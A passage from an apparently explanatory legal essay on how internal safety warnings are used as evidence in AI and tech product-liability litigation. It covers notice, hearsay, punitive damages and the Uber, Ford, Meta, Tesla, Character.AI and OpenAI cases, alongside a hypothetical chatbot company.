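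No public ruling on safety staff's records appears to exist in the ChatGPT injury cases as of early December 2026. In February a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In April, within days of suing, another plaintiff asked for faster discovery in *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for (1) A Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). An article in the National Law Review predicts that the coordinated plaintiffs will ask for internal safety evaluations, red-teaming records and messages about product plans. OpenAI will probably argue that some of these documents are privileged, and its success may depend on whether its staff wrote them to get legal advice or to decide what to release.

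## What an internal warning can prove

Suppose a judge orders OpenAI to hand over a red-teaming record in which a tester predicted the kind of harm that a plaintiff later suffered. Depending on her claims, the plaintiff may need to show that the company knew of the danger, could have built a safer product, misled the public or consciously disregarded the risk. She will almost always need to show that the product caused her injury. A staff warning is usually very good evidence of what the company knew but poor evidence of what caused the injury.

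### Notice and the Uber email

A company has notice of a risk if it knew or had been told of the risk before the harm occurred. A dated email to a person in charge is close to the best proof of notice. The email can be wrong about some details and still show that the company had a reason to investigate.

A warning can still be too vague to give notice of anything specific. Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving car unit, emailed executives a warning on March 13, 2018. Five days later, one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Fortune (2018) and Gizmodo Australia reported that the 890-word email went to the head of the unit, its vice president of software, and five other executives and lawyers.

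Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". He said one car had driven onto the sidewalk and complained that Uber had been slow to investigate some accidents, according to Smart Cities Dive. He also said the safety drivers, who sat behind the wheel to take over when the software failed, were poorly trained. Uber had recently begun letting them work alone, and Miller proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). Police later reported that the driver in the Tempe crash had been watching videos on her phone.

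Courts generally ask whether the company could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. They seldom require it to have foreseen exactly how, and nobody could expect Miller to have predicted that particular crash. The figures on damaged cars are fairly weak evidence of foreseeability, since frequent scrapes suggest a careless operation but don't show that it was likely to kill anyone. Miller's complaint about the drivers is much stronger evidence because it concerned the failure that the police described and proposed a remedy. If he had written only that the unit should "work on establishing a culture rooted in safety", another line from the email, Uber would have learned very little about what to fix.

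The timing of a warning matters too. In five days Uber could have stopped testing, or perhaps put two people in some of the cars, but it could hardly have retrained all its drivers. The Larkfield researcher also wrote only a week before the launch, but he asked for a delay, which takes no preparation.

### Whether a safer design was feasible

Safety staff often propose an alternative, and the proposal is some evidence that the alternative was possible. Miller's proposal was unusually good evidence because Uber had been running its cars with two people until shortly before. A proposal for something nobody has built is weaker evidence. A child-safety specialist may know what worries her about a chatbot but not know whether engineers can build a reliable age check.

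A safer version that already exists is better evidence than a memo. Breathitt County School District in Kentucky is suing Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube over the design of their platforms. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in her *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), cited evidence that TikTok had not given American users screen-time tools that were available in Douyin, the Chinese version, including one that forced users to rest. She also cited evidence that Meta would not launch a screen-time tool that was on by default because it would reduce growth and use. That reason helps the school district because it suggests that Meta could have built the tool and expected it to work.

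The warning also has to concern the product that harmed the plaintiff. In *Bowser v. Ford Motor Company* (2022), the California Court of Appeal upheld a verdict for a couple whose 2006 Ford truck kept losing power and stalling. Their lawyers had shown the jury a February 2004 email in which John Koszewnik, the director of Ford's diesel programme, complained that Ford would not make quality improvements that added cost. But Koszewnik later testified that Ford had approved the changes he wanted, and the couple's own expert conceded that Ford had made them by the 2005 model year. On that point, the email applied only to trucks older than the couple's. An internal test of a chatbot may likewise cover a version that the plaintiff never used.

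### Whether the company misled the public

To prove deception, a plaintiff has to compare the warning with something the company told the public on the same subject, because a company can ignore a warning without lying to anyone.

In a separate social media case against Meta, state attorneys general compared executives' testimony with internal documents. In 2021 Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, told Congress, "I disagree with calling our products addictive." Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, also told Congress that he did not believe the research suggested the products were addictive. The states had found a 2019 presentation on teenagers' well-being that described addiction as common on Instagram, and a 2019 email to Zuckerberg, copied to Mosseri, with statistics on "problematic use". They also had an email in which Davis mentioned "issues we are seeing crop up, such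 as around addiction".

Meta argued that its denials could not be false because psychiatric manuals do not list social media addiction as a disorder. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), because the denials were general and mentioned no diagnosis. A jury could reasonably take the denials to mean that Meta did not design its apps to make teenagers use them compulsively. She left the jury to decide whether the denials were true.

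The dates of the warnings matter. Meta told the BBC in 2018 that wanting something to be addictive did not "factor into" its design process at any stage. Emails from 2019 may help show that this was untrue, but they cannot show that Meta knew this in 2018. They are much better evidence against the 2021 testimony, which came after them.

Staff opinions also have limits as evidence that a public statement was false. One Meta employee called Instagram "a drug". Jurors might believe that the employee meant it and still conclude that it was an exaggeration. The plaintiff needs some evidence that the warning was correct, and usually that the person who made the public statement knew about the warning.

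### Whether executives consciously disregarded the danger

To win punitive damages, plaintiffs often need to prove that an executive consciously disregarded a danger, meaning that she knew harm was likely and went ahead anyway. A warning shows that somebody told her about the danger, but it does not prove that she read, understood and believed the warning.

An executive's reply is often better evidence of what she believed than the warning is. If Larkfield's vice president had written back, "Some of them will stop their medicine, but we can't miss the date," the user's lawyers would need little else. If she had written, "Engineering says this is fixed," she might have been careless not to check, but she would not have launched a product she believed was dangerous.

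The Ford case includes both kinds of response. Mark Freeland, an engine researcher, presented evidence of problems to Koszewnik and others, and testified that most of the people present "strongly disagreed" with him. If they disagreed honestly, they were at worst mistaken. In an email, Mike Frommann, a warranty manager, wrote that the engine had exceeded Ford's own limits for cylinder pressure. He worried that Ford might face a class action if the limits came out through a subpoena, and added, "I recommend we delete these e-mails." He probably thought the emails could harm Ford. Frommann explained that the email could mislead readers, and Ford did recall and recalibrate the engine. The jury found that Ford had committed fraud, though nobody can say how much this email contributed to the verdict.

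### Whether the product caused the harm

A warning is a prediction, and later harm does not prove that the predicted danger caused it. The Larkfield email helps to show that the character could tell a user to stop taking her medicine, but not that the character told this user to stop, that she stopped as a result, or that stopping made her ill. Her lawyers would need the record of her chats for the first point, probably her own testimony for the second, and a doctor's for the third.

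A plaintiff whose claim is about a rejected precaution also has to show that the precaution would have helped. The Tempe crash is a relatively easy case because a second person in the car might well have noticed that the driver was looking at her phone. But that person might have been looking at a laptop, or might have spoken up too late. A jury would want to know how often two-person crews had caught such lapses before.

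The Breathitt ruling shows how a plaintiff can fill this gap. Internal documents were the evidence that the companies knew children were using their platforms and had weak controls. The district relied on its own evidence for the effect on its schools. In a 2021 survey, 19.2 percent of its sixth graders said they checked social media "every couple of minutes". A principal and a counsellor described how compulsive use disrupted their work, and experts explained how the platforms' design could produce it. Gonzalez Rogers held that a jury could infer causation from this evidence. Under Kentucky law, the companies' conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, but it need not have been the only one. The jury can rely on circumstantial evidence if it points to a probable cause, not just a possible one.

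Internal documents can also help indirectly, through expert witnesses. In September 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the social media cases in California's state courts, let the plaintiffs' experts testify about them, according to *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025). The companies had accused the experts of cherry-picking and reading too much into their data, but Kuhl said the companies could raise such criticisms in cross-examination. An expert who combines a company's research with independent studies has a much stronger argument about causation than a lawyer who reads out one email from a worried employee.

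### Hearsay and who may speak for a company

The judge has to admit this evidence before jurors can see it. The usual objection is hearsay, and whether it succeeds depends on why the plaintiff is offering the document.

If the user's lawyers offer the Larkfield email only to show that the vice president had received a warning, it is not hearsay, because she would have received the warning even if every number in it were wrong. If they offer it to prove that 31 of 200 test chats went wrong, it is hearsay, and they need a rule that makes it admissible. They could also call the researcher as a witness instead.

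In federal court, Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a plaintiff use an employee's statement against the employer if the employee made it while still working there and it concerned a matter within the scope of the job. Many older cases had required the employee to have "speaking authority". vLex's *Agent Admissions* illustrates the change with a truck driver who caused a crash and admitted that he had been drinking. Under the older requirement, the injured person could not use the admission against the trucking company because the driver had no authority to make it on the company's behalf. The modern rule also covers messages between colleagues.

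Miller's email would therefore be easy to admit in federal court, since he managed test operations and was writing about them while still at Uber. He left the same month, and the rule would not have applied if he had sent the same words to a friend after leaving. It probably also wouldn't apply to a warning about the companion from an engineer on Larkfield's payments team who had heard alarming things about it over lunch.

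The rule works only against the employer. Larkfield cannot use it to offer its own vice president's email about the repair as proof that engineers made the repair. Meta would have the same difficulty with the February 2024 message about Zuckerberg's opposition to adults' romantic chats with under-18 characters. It may, however, be able to add missing parts of a document that the other side quotes selectively. A company usually has to give its side through a live witness, whom the plaintiff can cross-examine.

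Many of the ChatGPT injury cases are in California's state courts, which use a rule that looks much stricter. *Evidence Code section 1222* (California Legislature, 1965) requires that the company authorised the person to make statements for it about the subject, and few companies authorise a safety researcher to say that a product is dangerous.

In the *Bowser* case, the California Court of Appeal read the section more broadly than its wording suggests. The judges rejected Ford's argument that messages between employees could never qualify. They held that a high position can be enough to show authority, and that a plaintiff can rely on a more junior employee's statement by proving what his or her job involved. They then went through Ford's documents author by author:

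| Author or document | Admissible to prove that its contents were true? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Koszewnik, director of the diesel programme | Yes | His job was to sort out the engine's problems |
| Freeland, engine researcher | Yes | A senior director sat through his presentation |
| Johnston, product concern engineer | Yes | He monitored complaints and worked on repairs |
| Henderson, purchasing manager | No | The couple proved his title but not his duties |
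| Eeley, who monitored calls to a repair hotline | No | Nothing showed that relaying a call with an executive was part of his job |
| Two unsigned documents | No | Nobody knew who wrote them |

In California, a job title in an email signature does not count as proof that the writer held the job. A federal judge must consider the statement itself, but the plaintiff also needs other evidence. The California judges also mentioned an earlier case in which the title "Director of Regulatory Affairs" did not show that its holder was authorized to admit that a product had not been proven safe. The title "Head of AI safety" might not be enough on its own either. A plaintiff's lawyer in California should therefore use depositions to ask safety staff what their duties were, who received their reports and whether executives expected them to give warnings.

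The appeals judges would have let the couple use the rejected documents to show what Ford's employees knew. The trial judge had admitted the documents without limiting the jury to that use, but the appeals judges considered any error harmless because the couple had plenty of other proof that the engine was faulty. A plaintiff whose only evidence of a danger is an unsigned memo would have a much weaker case.

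### A meeting summary, layer by layer

When one person reports what another said, each statement must separately satisfy the hearsay rule. The February 2024 summary of what Zuckerberg wanted for Meta's AI companions has at least two layers, what he said and the author's report of it, and a third if the author heard it from someone else.

| Layer | Under the federal rule | Under California's rule |
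|---|---|---|
| What Zuckerberg said | Admissible against Meta, because he was talking about his job | Admissible, because a chief executive can speak for the company |
| The author's report that he said it | Admissible if reporting on meetings was part of the author's job | Admissible with separate proof of the author's identity and duties |
| What an attendee told an absent author | Admissible if the attendee's account also falls within his or her job | Admissible with proof of the attendee's duties too |

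New Mexico's rule closely follows the federal one, so the state had the easier task. In California, an unsigned summary could fail at the second layer even though nobody doubts that Zuckerberg could speak for Meta. Scott Eeley's email failed this way. In it, he complained to Koszewnik that a Ford executive, Frank Ligon, had pressed him on the phone to "confess" that the engine was "crap". Ligon was senior enough to speak for Ford, but the couple had not shown that Eeley's job included passing on what Ligon said.

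A further problem arises when the person who wrote the warning did not see the events it describes, because witnesses normally have to testify from personal knowledge. *Gossiping Agents* (2013), a litigation article, describes how lawyers use this requirement to challenge employees' statements about events they did not see. These objections generally fail in federal courts. In a well-known appeal about a wolf that had allegedly bitten a child, the judges held that the keeper's statements were admissible against his employer even though he had not seen the incident, according to LexPlug's *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center*.

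The "Mark decision" message is harder to admit into evidence than the summary, because the plaintiff would have to account for everyone who relayed the decision. Even if the message can't be used to prove what Zuckerberg decided, it may still show what the employee believed he had decided, which could explain why staff stopped asking for parental controls.

### Unfair prejudice and requests to exclude

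Even if a document passes the hearsay rules, a judge can exclude it under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. In the wolf case, the hearsay rule allowed the minutes of a board meeting about the bite to be used against the employer, but the appeals judges accepted their exclusion under Rule 403 because the minutes proved so little. A third-hand meeting summary might be excluded for the same reason.

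Damaging evidence is unfairly prejudicial only if it encourages jurors to decide for a bad reason, such as dislike of a billionaire. Lawyers usually object to such evidence before trial in motions in limine, which ask the judge to keep specified evidence from the jury. In January 2026, before the New Mexico trial, Meta asked the judge to exclude research on social media and young people's mental health, as well as references to its AI chatbots and to Zuckerberg's time at Harvard, Wired reported. His time at Harvard has little to do with whether Meta misled people about child safety, but the research and the chatbots are much more relevant to the state's case.

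Meta tried again before the states' federal trial over social media, and Gonzalez Rogers denied all five of its motions in July 2026. One would have excluded internal studies of the platforms' risks, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230* (2026). MLex's *Meta loses bid to block evidence from trial against state AGs* (2026) describes the same motion as seeking to exclude evidence that Meta had failed to warn users. The states were not suing Meta for failing to warn, but Gonzalez Rogers had indicated at a June hearing that they could still show what the company knew and had not told the public, according to Daily Journal's *Meta loses bid to exclude internal evidence before August trial* (2026). In July she wrote that granting the request would "effectively disembowel the case", since the studies were relevant to whether Meta's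 public statements were false and whether it knew they were.

The judge wrote that some examples might be unfairly prejudicial and prove little, and she let Meta submit a narrower request. The states also lost two of their three motions because the requests were too broad, and won only part of the third. Yuan (2026), in *Judge rejects Meta, AGs' requests to limit evidence*, notes that the judge left room to revisit the issues later. A company therefore has a better chance of excluding one inflammatory message than its whole internal history.

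### Whether a plaintiff can use a later safety fix

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from using a repair made after the injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. If Larkfield adds a filter on medical topics a month after the user falls ill, her lawyers cannot argue to the jury that the company added it because it knew the product was broken. The rule exists because companies might otherwise put off repairs while a lawsuit was pending.

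The rule has exceptions. If Larkfield claims that a filter was impossible, the user's lawyers can point to the one it built. They may also be able to mention that filter if the vice president testifies that the companion was already as safe as anyone could make it. Larkfield can avoid the first exception by conceding that a filter was feasible, and a cautious defence lawyer often will.

California's rule excluding evidence of later fixes is narrower than the federal rule. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that the rule does not apply to strict liability claims, in which the plaintiff has to prove that a product was defective but not that the company was careless. A plaintiff who brings such a claim over a chatbot in a California court may therefore be able to use a later fix that a federal judge would exclude.

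Rule 407 does not exclude a recommendation that staff made before the injury. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, and the rule might prevent a teenager injured that summer from using the announcement to prove fault. It would not prevent the same plaintiff from using the March 2024 message that staff had "pushed hard" for the controls for much the same purpose.

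Sometimes a company wants the jury to hear about its fixes. Before the federal trial, the states asked Gonzalez Rogers to keep Meta's policy changes since the lawsuit out of the jury phase, one of the requests she rejected as too broad. Rule 407 would not have helped the states, because it bars using a repair to prove fault, and Meta presumably wanted the jury to give it credit for the changes.

### The effect of hindsight

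Jurors who read a warning already know that somebody was hurt. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested how much such knowledge affects people's judgement of a precaution. The researchers played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Ice or debris might lodge under the bridge in winter and flood the riverbank. An operator to raise the bridge would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent.

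One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before anything had happened. The others heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against a winter operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. In both versions, the city's disaster-preparedness commission had written a memo recommending that the city consider an operator, and the commission's chairman accused the engineer who presented the memo of being overzealous. This resembles a dispute between safety staff and an executive.

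At the planning hearing, 6 of 25 students (24 percent) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 29 of 51 (57 percent) thought the city should have hired one. The judge told about half of the trial group to imagine how events might have turned out differently, but this made almost no difference. Of those who heard the instruction, 56 percent held the city liable, compared with 58 percent of the rest.

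The students decided alone, whereas jurors deliberate, and nobody told the trial group that the bakery had the burden of proof. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that this omission may have enlarged the effect. A trial may also make people want to blame someone, however likely they think the harm was. The direction of the gap is therefore more reliable than its size. The result suggests that most people can find an AI company's decision negligent after an injury, even if most would have accepted it before launch.

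A warning written before the harm partly corrects for this bias, because its author did not know the outcome. But lawyers find the warning by starting from the injury and searching thousands of earlier messages for one that matches. How much the match proves depends on how often the same staff warned about products that turned out to be fine.

### How much a warning changes the odds

In an invented example, a company launches 100 products, 10 of which prove harmful, and its safety staff warned about 9 of those 10. The table shows how large the difference can be by comparing staff who also warned about half of the 90 harmless launches with staff who warned about very few of them.

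| | Frequent warnings | Rare warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful launches that staff warned about | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Harmless launches that staff warned about | 45 of 90 | 5 of 90 |
| Chance of harm after a warning | 9 of 54, about 17% | 9 of 14, about 64% |
| Chance of harm without a warning | 1 of 46, about 2% | 1 of 86, about 1% |

Before the safety staff say anything, a launch has a 10 percent chance of proving harmful. A warning from the first team raises that chance to only about 17 percent, while a warning from the second raises it to about 64 percent. Yet both teams caught the same nine dangerous products, so a plaintiff's lawyer could truthfully tell a jury that either team had been right about nine of the ten launches that went wrong.

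The difference matters most to a claim of conscious disregard. An executive who has heard 54 warnings, 45 of which were not followed by harm, can more easily say that she did not expect harm this time. That is not a complete defence, because a 17 percent chance of harm may be more than enough to justify a precaution. In the earlier example, delaying Larkfield's launch was worthwhile if the chance of harm was above 4 percent.

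A company could ask to show the jury all the other warnings, but the jury would then learn that safety staff had objected to more than half of its launches, and might conclude that the company never listened to them. The calculation also gives every warning equal weight, while a sensible executive would take some more seriously than others.

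## Whose knowledge and decisions count as the company's

A company knows things only through its people, so a court that asks what the company knew has to decide whose knowledge counts. Almost any employee's knowledge may be enough for compensation, but a plaintiff who wants punitive damages generally has to trace the wrong to someone near the top of the company.

### Knowledge acquired on the job

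American courts generally treat a company as knowing whatever its employees know about matters material to their jobs. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers, restated this rule in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). The Larkfield researcher's job was to test the character, so Larkfield knew about the 31 bad chats when he did, even if the vice president never opened his email. What the payments engineer heard about them over lunch would not have counted as the company's knowledge.

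An ignored warning can therefore help a user who wants only compensation nearly as much as an executive override would. The company also has to pay for harm caused by the ordinary carelessness of employees doing their jobs, whatever their rank.

The rule is harder to apply when no one person knew all the relevant facts. Suppose the researcher knows that the character tells users to stop their medicine, while a Larkfield engineer knows that the medical filter is broken. Each may think the problem is under control. OpenAI had a similar gap in knowledge in the Hugging Face affair, when the leaders who handled a related incident did not know about the message board that an internal team had seen.

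Some courts add together what different employees know and treat the total as the company's knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for a smaller sum. The law required the bank to report these withdrawals, but it did not. The trial judge told jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court upheld the bank's conviction, reasoning that companies spread knowledge among employees when they divide up work.

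Other judges reject this method for claims that require dishonesty. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to apply it in a fraud case against the contractor SAIC, because it would have let jurors find that the company knowingly made false claims even if no employee knew they were false. The refusal seems right for fraud, since two employees who each know only half of the facts have not lied. Combining employees' knowledge makes more sense in a negligence case, where the complaint is often that the company should have combined what they knew.

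### Punitive damages in California

California Civil Code section 3294 sets two main conditions for awarding punitive damages against a company. The plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. An officer, director or managing agent must also have committed, authorised or ratified the wrong, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others' safety or rights.

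Malice includes both intending to hurt someone and "despicable conduct" by a person who willfully and consciously disregards the safety of others. Oppression means subjecting someone to cruel and unjust hardship in conscious disregard of their rights, and fraud means intentional deception. To ratify a wrong is to approve it afterwards. Larkfield's vice president would do so if she learned that an engineer had switched off a safety filter to increase usage and told him to leave it off.

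The second condition exists because punishing an employer for an employee's malice would "punish a man for that of which he is not guilty", as a California judge wrote in 1896. The California Supreme Court quoted that line in *White v. Ultramar, Inc* (1999), where it settled who counts as a managing agent. Ultramar had fired Thomas White, an assistant manager at a convenience store, after he testified at a former manager's unemployment hearing. The company said he had taken a soda without paying. A jury awarded him $42,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages.

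Lorraine Salla, who fired White, was a zone manager in charge of eight stores and at least 65 employees. The judges found that she was a managing agent because her superiors had left most or all of the running of the stores to her. They held that the power to hire and fire was not enough, because a managing agent must have "substantial discretionary authority over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy". Salla had consulted the human resources department before firing White, but the judges thought she could have acted without it.

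A head of safety could fall on either side of this line. The table applies the test to several people at Larkfield.

| Person | Managing agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who tests the character | Almost certainly not | He reports results and sets no policy |
| Head of safety who only advises on launches | Probably not | Somebody else can reject the advice |
| Head of safety who can block a launch or writes the safety rules | Probably | Those decisions become company policy |
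| Vice president who decides when to launch | Probably | She controls a significant part of the business |
| Chief executive | No need to ask | Officers count automatically |

An employee's title does not determine whether they are a managing agent. In *King v. U.S. Bank* (2020), a human resources generalist who oversaw a banking division qualified, as the Santa Barbara County Superior Court noted in a later ruling. A company cannot easily settle the question with sworn statements either. Kiewit, a construction firm, filed declarations in which employees denied having any real say over corporate policy. One of the employees in dispute was its equal employment opportunity officer, whose job was similar to a head of safety's. The California Court of Appeal (2013) let a jury decide whether that officer was a managing agent.

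In most disputes of the kind described so far, the plaintiff can rely on the decision of the executive who refused a delay, because executives with the power to refuse are usually officers or managing agents. The head of safety does not need to be one, since someone who argued for a delay has not consciously disregarded anyone's safety. An executive override can therefore connect the warning to someone whose decision counts as the company's, which an ignored warning often cannot. The plaintiff still has to prove that the executive expected harm and behaved despicably.

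The head of safety's position in the company matters more when he or she approved the danger. For example, Meta staff, including the chief ethicist, approved the company's chatbot content standards. People who can decide such rules for the whole company look much like managing agents, though no court has ruled on whether the Meta staff were.

A plaintiff may be able to prove malice without naming the executive responsible. In *Romo v. Ford Motor Co.* (2002), a Bronco rollover case, a California appeals court held that jurors could infer malice among people with authority without tying it to a particular officer or committee on a particular date. The U.S. Supreme Court later sent the case back over the size of the award. This approach keeps a large company from avoiding liability by spreading decisions across committees, but jurors still need clear and convincing evidence that somebody with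 authority knew of the danger.

### Internal records in the Ford Pinto case

The best-known case in which plaintiffs used internal records to win punitive damages is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in 1981. In May 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and it caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived but was severely disfigured.

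Ford crash-tested prototypes and production Pintos during development. At 21 miles per hour, the fuel tank moved forward and bolts or other parts punctured it. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have reinforced the rear, smoothed the axle, improved the bumper and added space. Those changes would have made the tank safe when hit at 34 to 38 miles per hour by a car like the one that hit Gray's. That car was going 28 to 37 miles per hour, so the changes would probably have prevented the fire. Many warnings lack this link between the rejected precaution and the injury.

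The plaintiffs also showed who had seen the test results. Engineers signed off on their parts of the Pinto to their supervisors, and the sign-offs continued up through two vice presidents to Lee Iacocca, the executive who had conceived the car. The test results had gone up the same chain. At a meeting in April 1971, a vice president and others discussed a report on how much Ford would save by putting off even minimal fixes.

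Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that senior management knew of the danger and went ahead to save money. He also said two engineers had told him they were powerless to change the design. Ford argued that this showed the engineers were not managers, so their knowledge could not justify punishing the company. The judges replied that the engineers had either asked management for a change or, knowing management's attitude, decided to do nothing. In either case, people with managerial authority had decided against a fix.

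That reasoning covers cases that the definition of an executive override does not. If staff stop asking for a safeguard because they know management will refuse, nobody rejects a recommendation, but a court may still treat the missing safeguard as management's choice. A plaintiff would need good evidence of management's attitude, since staff may also stop asking because they have changed their minds about the safeguard.

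The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge made Grimshaw choose between $3.5 million in punitive damages and a new trial, and the appeals court upheld the lower figure. The trial judge also refused Ford's request to require clear and convincing proof of malice. That was correct under the law at the time, but California adopted the standard in 1987, so a plaintiff relying on the same documents today would have to meet a higher standard of proof.

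### How much of the Pinto story is a myth

In the simpler version of the Pinto story that most people know, Ford compared the price of a repair with the price of human lives and chose to let people die in fires. The 1977 Mother Jones article *Pinto Madness* made the story famous. According to the article, Ford waited eight years to improve the car because its cost-benefit analysis "said it wasn't profitable to make the changes sooner".

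Gary Schwartz, a law professor, challenged this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford prepared the notorious analysis for federal regulators in 1973, after the crash that injured Grimshaw, and it covered rollover fires across the American car industry. It could not show why Ford had approved the Pinto's fuel tank several years earlier. The appeals judges discussed a different document, a report on cost savings.

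Schwartz also doubted that the car was a firetrap. Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) lists several of his figures. According to an exhibit from Ford's later criminal trial in Indiana, which ended in acquittal, the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars each year, compared with 7.3 for compacts and subcompacts generally. In 1975 the Pinto's overall fatality rate was 8.7 percent below the subcompact average.

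These numbers rebut the charge that the Pinto was unusually deadly, but not Grimshaw's case, which was about fires after a rear impact. In another Ford analysis that Schwartz cites, the Pinto's death rate from such fires was about 22 percent higher than that of comparable small cars. He warned that the comparison was unreliable because it included Volkswagen Beetles, whose fuel tanks were not at the back, and some Pintos that Ford had already modified.

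"Myth" is therefore a fair description of the popular story, but not of the evidence at trial. Ford had test results showing a weakness and knew of cheap ways to reduce it. But the press account and the testimony were less independent than they look, because Copp told Schwartz he had been a major source for the Mother Jones article.

Schwartz identified a more lasting difficulty, that the law encourages companies to compare risks with benefits but jurors may punish them for doing it. Two weeks before the Grimshaw case went to the jury, the California Supreme Court had decided *Barker v. Lull Engineering*. Page (2002) explains in *A Voice of Reason* that one of that decision's tests for a defective design asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Larkfield's vice president would need to make such a comparison to decide sensibly about a $2 million delay, but it could look dreadful when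 shown to jurors. A fair jury would ask whether she had counted the injuries honestly and what she did with the result.

### What Tesla's executives knew about Autopilot

Punitive damages are much harder to win in Florida than in California, and that difference affected one of the first serious attempts to punish a company for what its executives knew about an AI product. In March 2019, Jeremy Banner turned on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, about ten seconds before his car drove under a truck crossing the road. The car did not brake, and Banner died instantly.

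A driver named Joshua Brown had died in 2016 in a crash similar to Banner's. In November 2023 Judge Reid Scott found it reasonable to conclude that Tesla "through its CEO and engineers was acutely aware" of Autopilot's failure to detect cross traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence that Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023). BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Scott based this on witness testimony. He let Banner's estate seek punitive damages, partly because Tesla had neither fixed the problem nor restricted Autopilot to roads without cross traffic. The ruling allowed the estate to argue to a jury that Musk had known of a defect, but did not itself find that he had.

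In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (2025), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge. For punitive damages, Florida requires negligence as serious as criminal manslaughter, and gross negligence is not enough. The appeals judges saw no evidence that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its features were "likely to cause death or great bodily injury". They noted that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry and regulatory standards. Tesla had also told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and the car displayed a reminder each time they used the steering feature.

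The decision is consistent with Scott having been right about what Tesla knew. Executives can know that a system sometimes misses a crossing truck and still expect an attentive driver to brake. But the appeals judges gave great weight to Tesla's warnings and said little about whether Tesla expected drivers to obey them. An internal study showing that drivers routinely looked away would have been much better evidence for the estate than proof that executives knew about Brown's crash.

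In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami reached a very different result over another 2019 crash, which killed Naibel Benavides Leon. It blamed the driver for 67 percent of the harm and Tesla for 33 percent, according to the Marquette Law School Faculty Blog (2025), and awarded $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that references to Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). In February 2026, the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites the Banner ruling in its *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*. The appeal may show whether evidence about an executive's public promises can meet Florida's high bar.

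### Google's alleged knowledge of Character.AI's dangers

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether one company's internal research can show that it knew about another company's product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to an AI companion on Character.AI. She sued in a Florida federal court, naming the company that ran Character.AI; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, where the two men had worked on an earlier chatbot.

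Garcia alleged that Google had considered the founders' technology too risky to release under its own name, and that its researchers had described the danger of people reading human meaning into a chatbot's text. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. She held that the allegations, if true, supported the inference that Google actually knew the company was distributing a defective product.

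This inference would have been open to challenge at trial. Research on an earlier Google model is evidence that Google understood the general danger, but Character Technologies had built a different product and chosen its own safeguards. What the founders learned after leaving Google would not have strengthened the inference, because Google could not have known it through them as employees. They left in 2021 and returned in August 2024, about six months after Setzer's death.

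In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so the case never reached a jury. Later plaintiffs can use Conway's order as a guide to what they must allege, but it contains no finding about what anyone at Google knew.

### Altman and the Raine lawsuit

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16, sued Sam Altman as well as OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, relying partly on the shortened testing of GPT-4o. They allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming.

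If they prove this, they will have little trouble meeting the second condition of section 3294, since a chief executive is an officer. They would still need clear and convincing evidence that Altman expected harm to users and ignored it. The public record only partly supports their case, because published accounts of the rushed testing attribute the launch date to OpenAI's leaders as a group.

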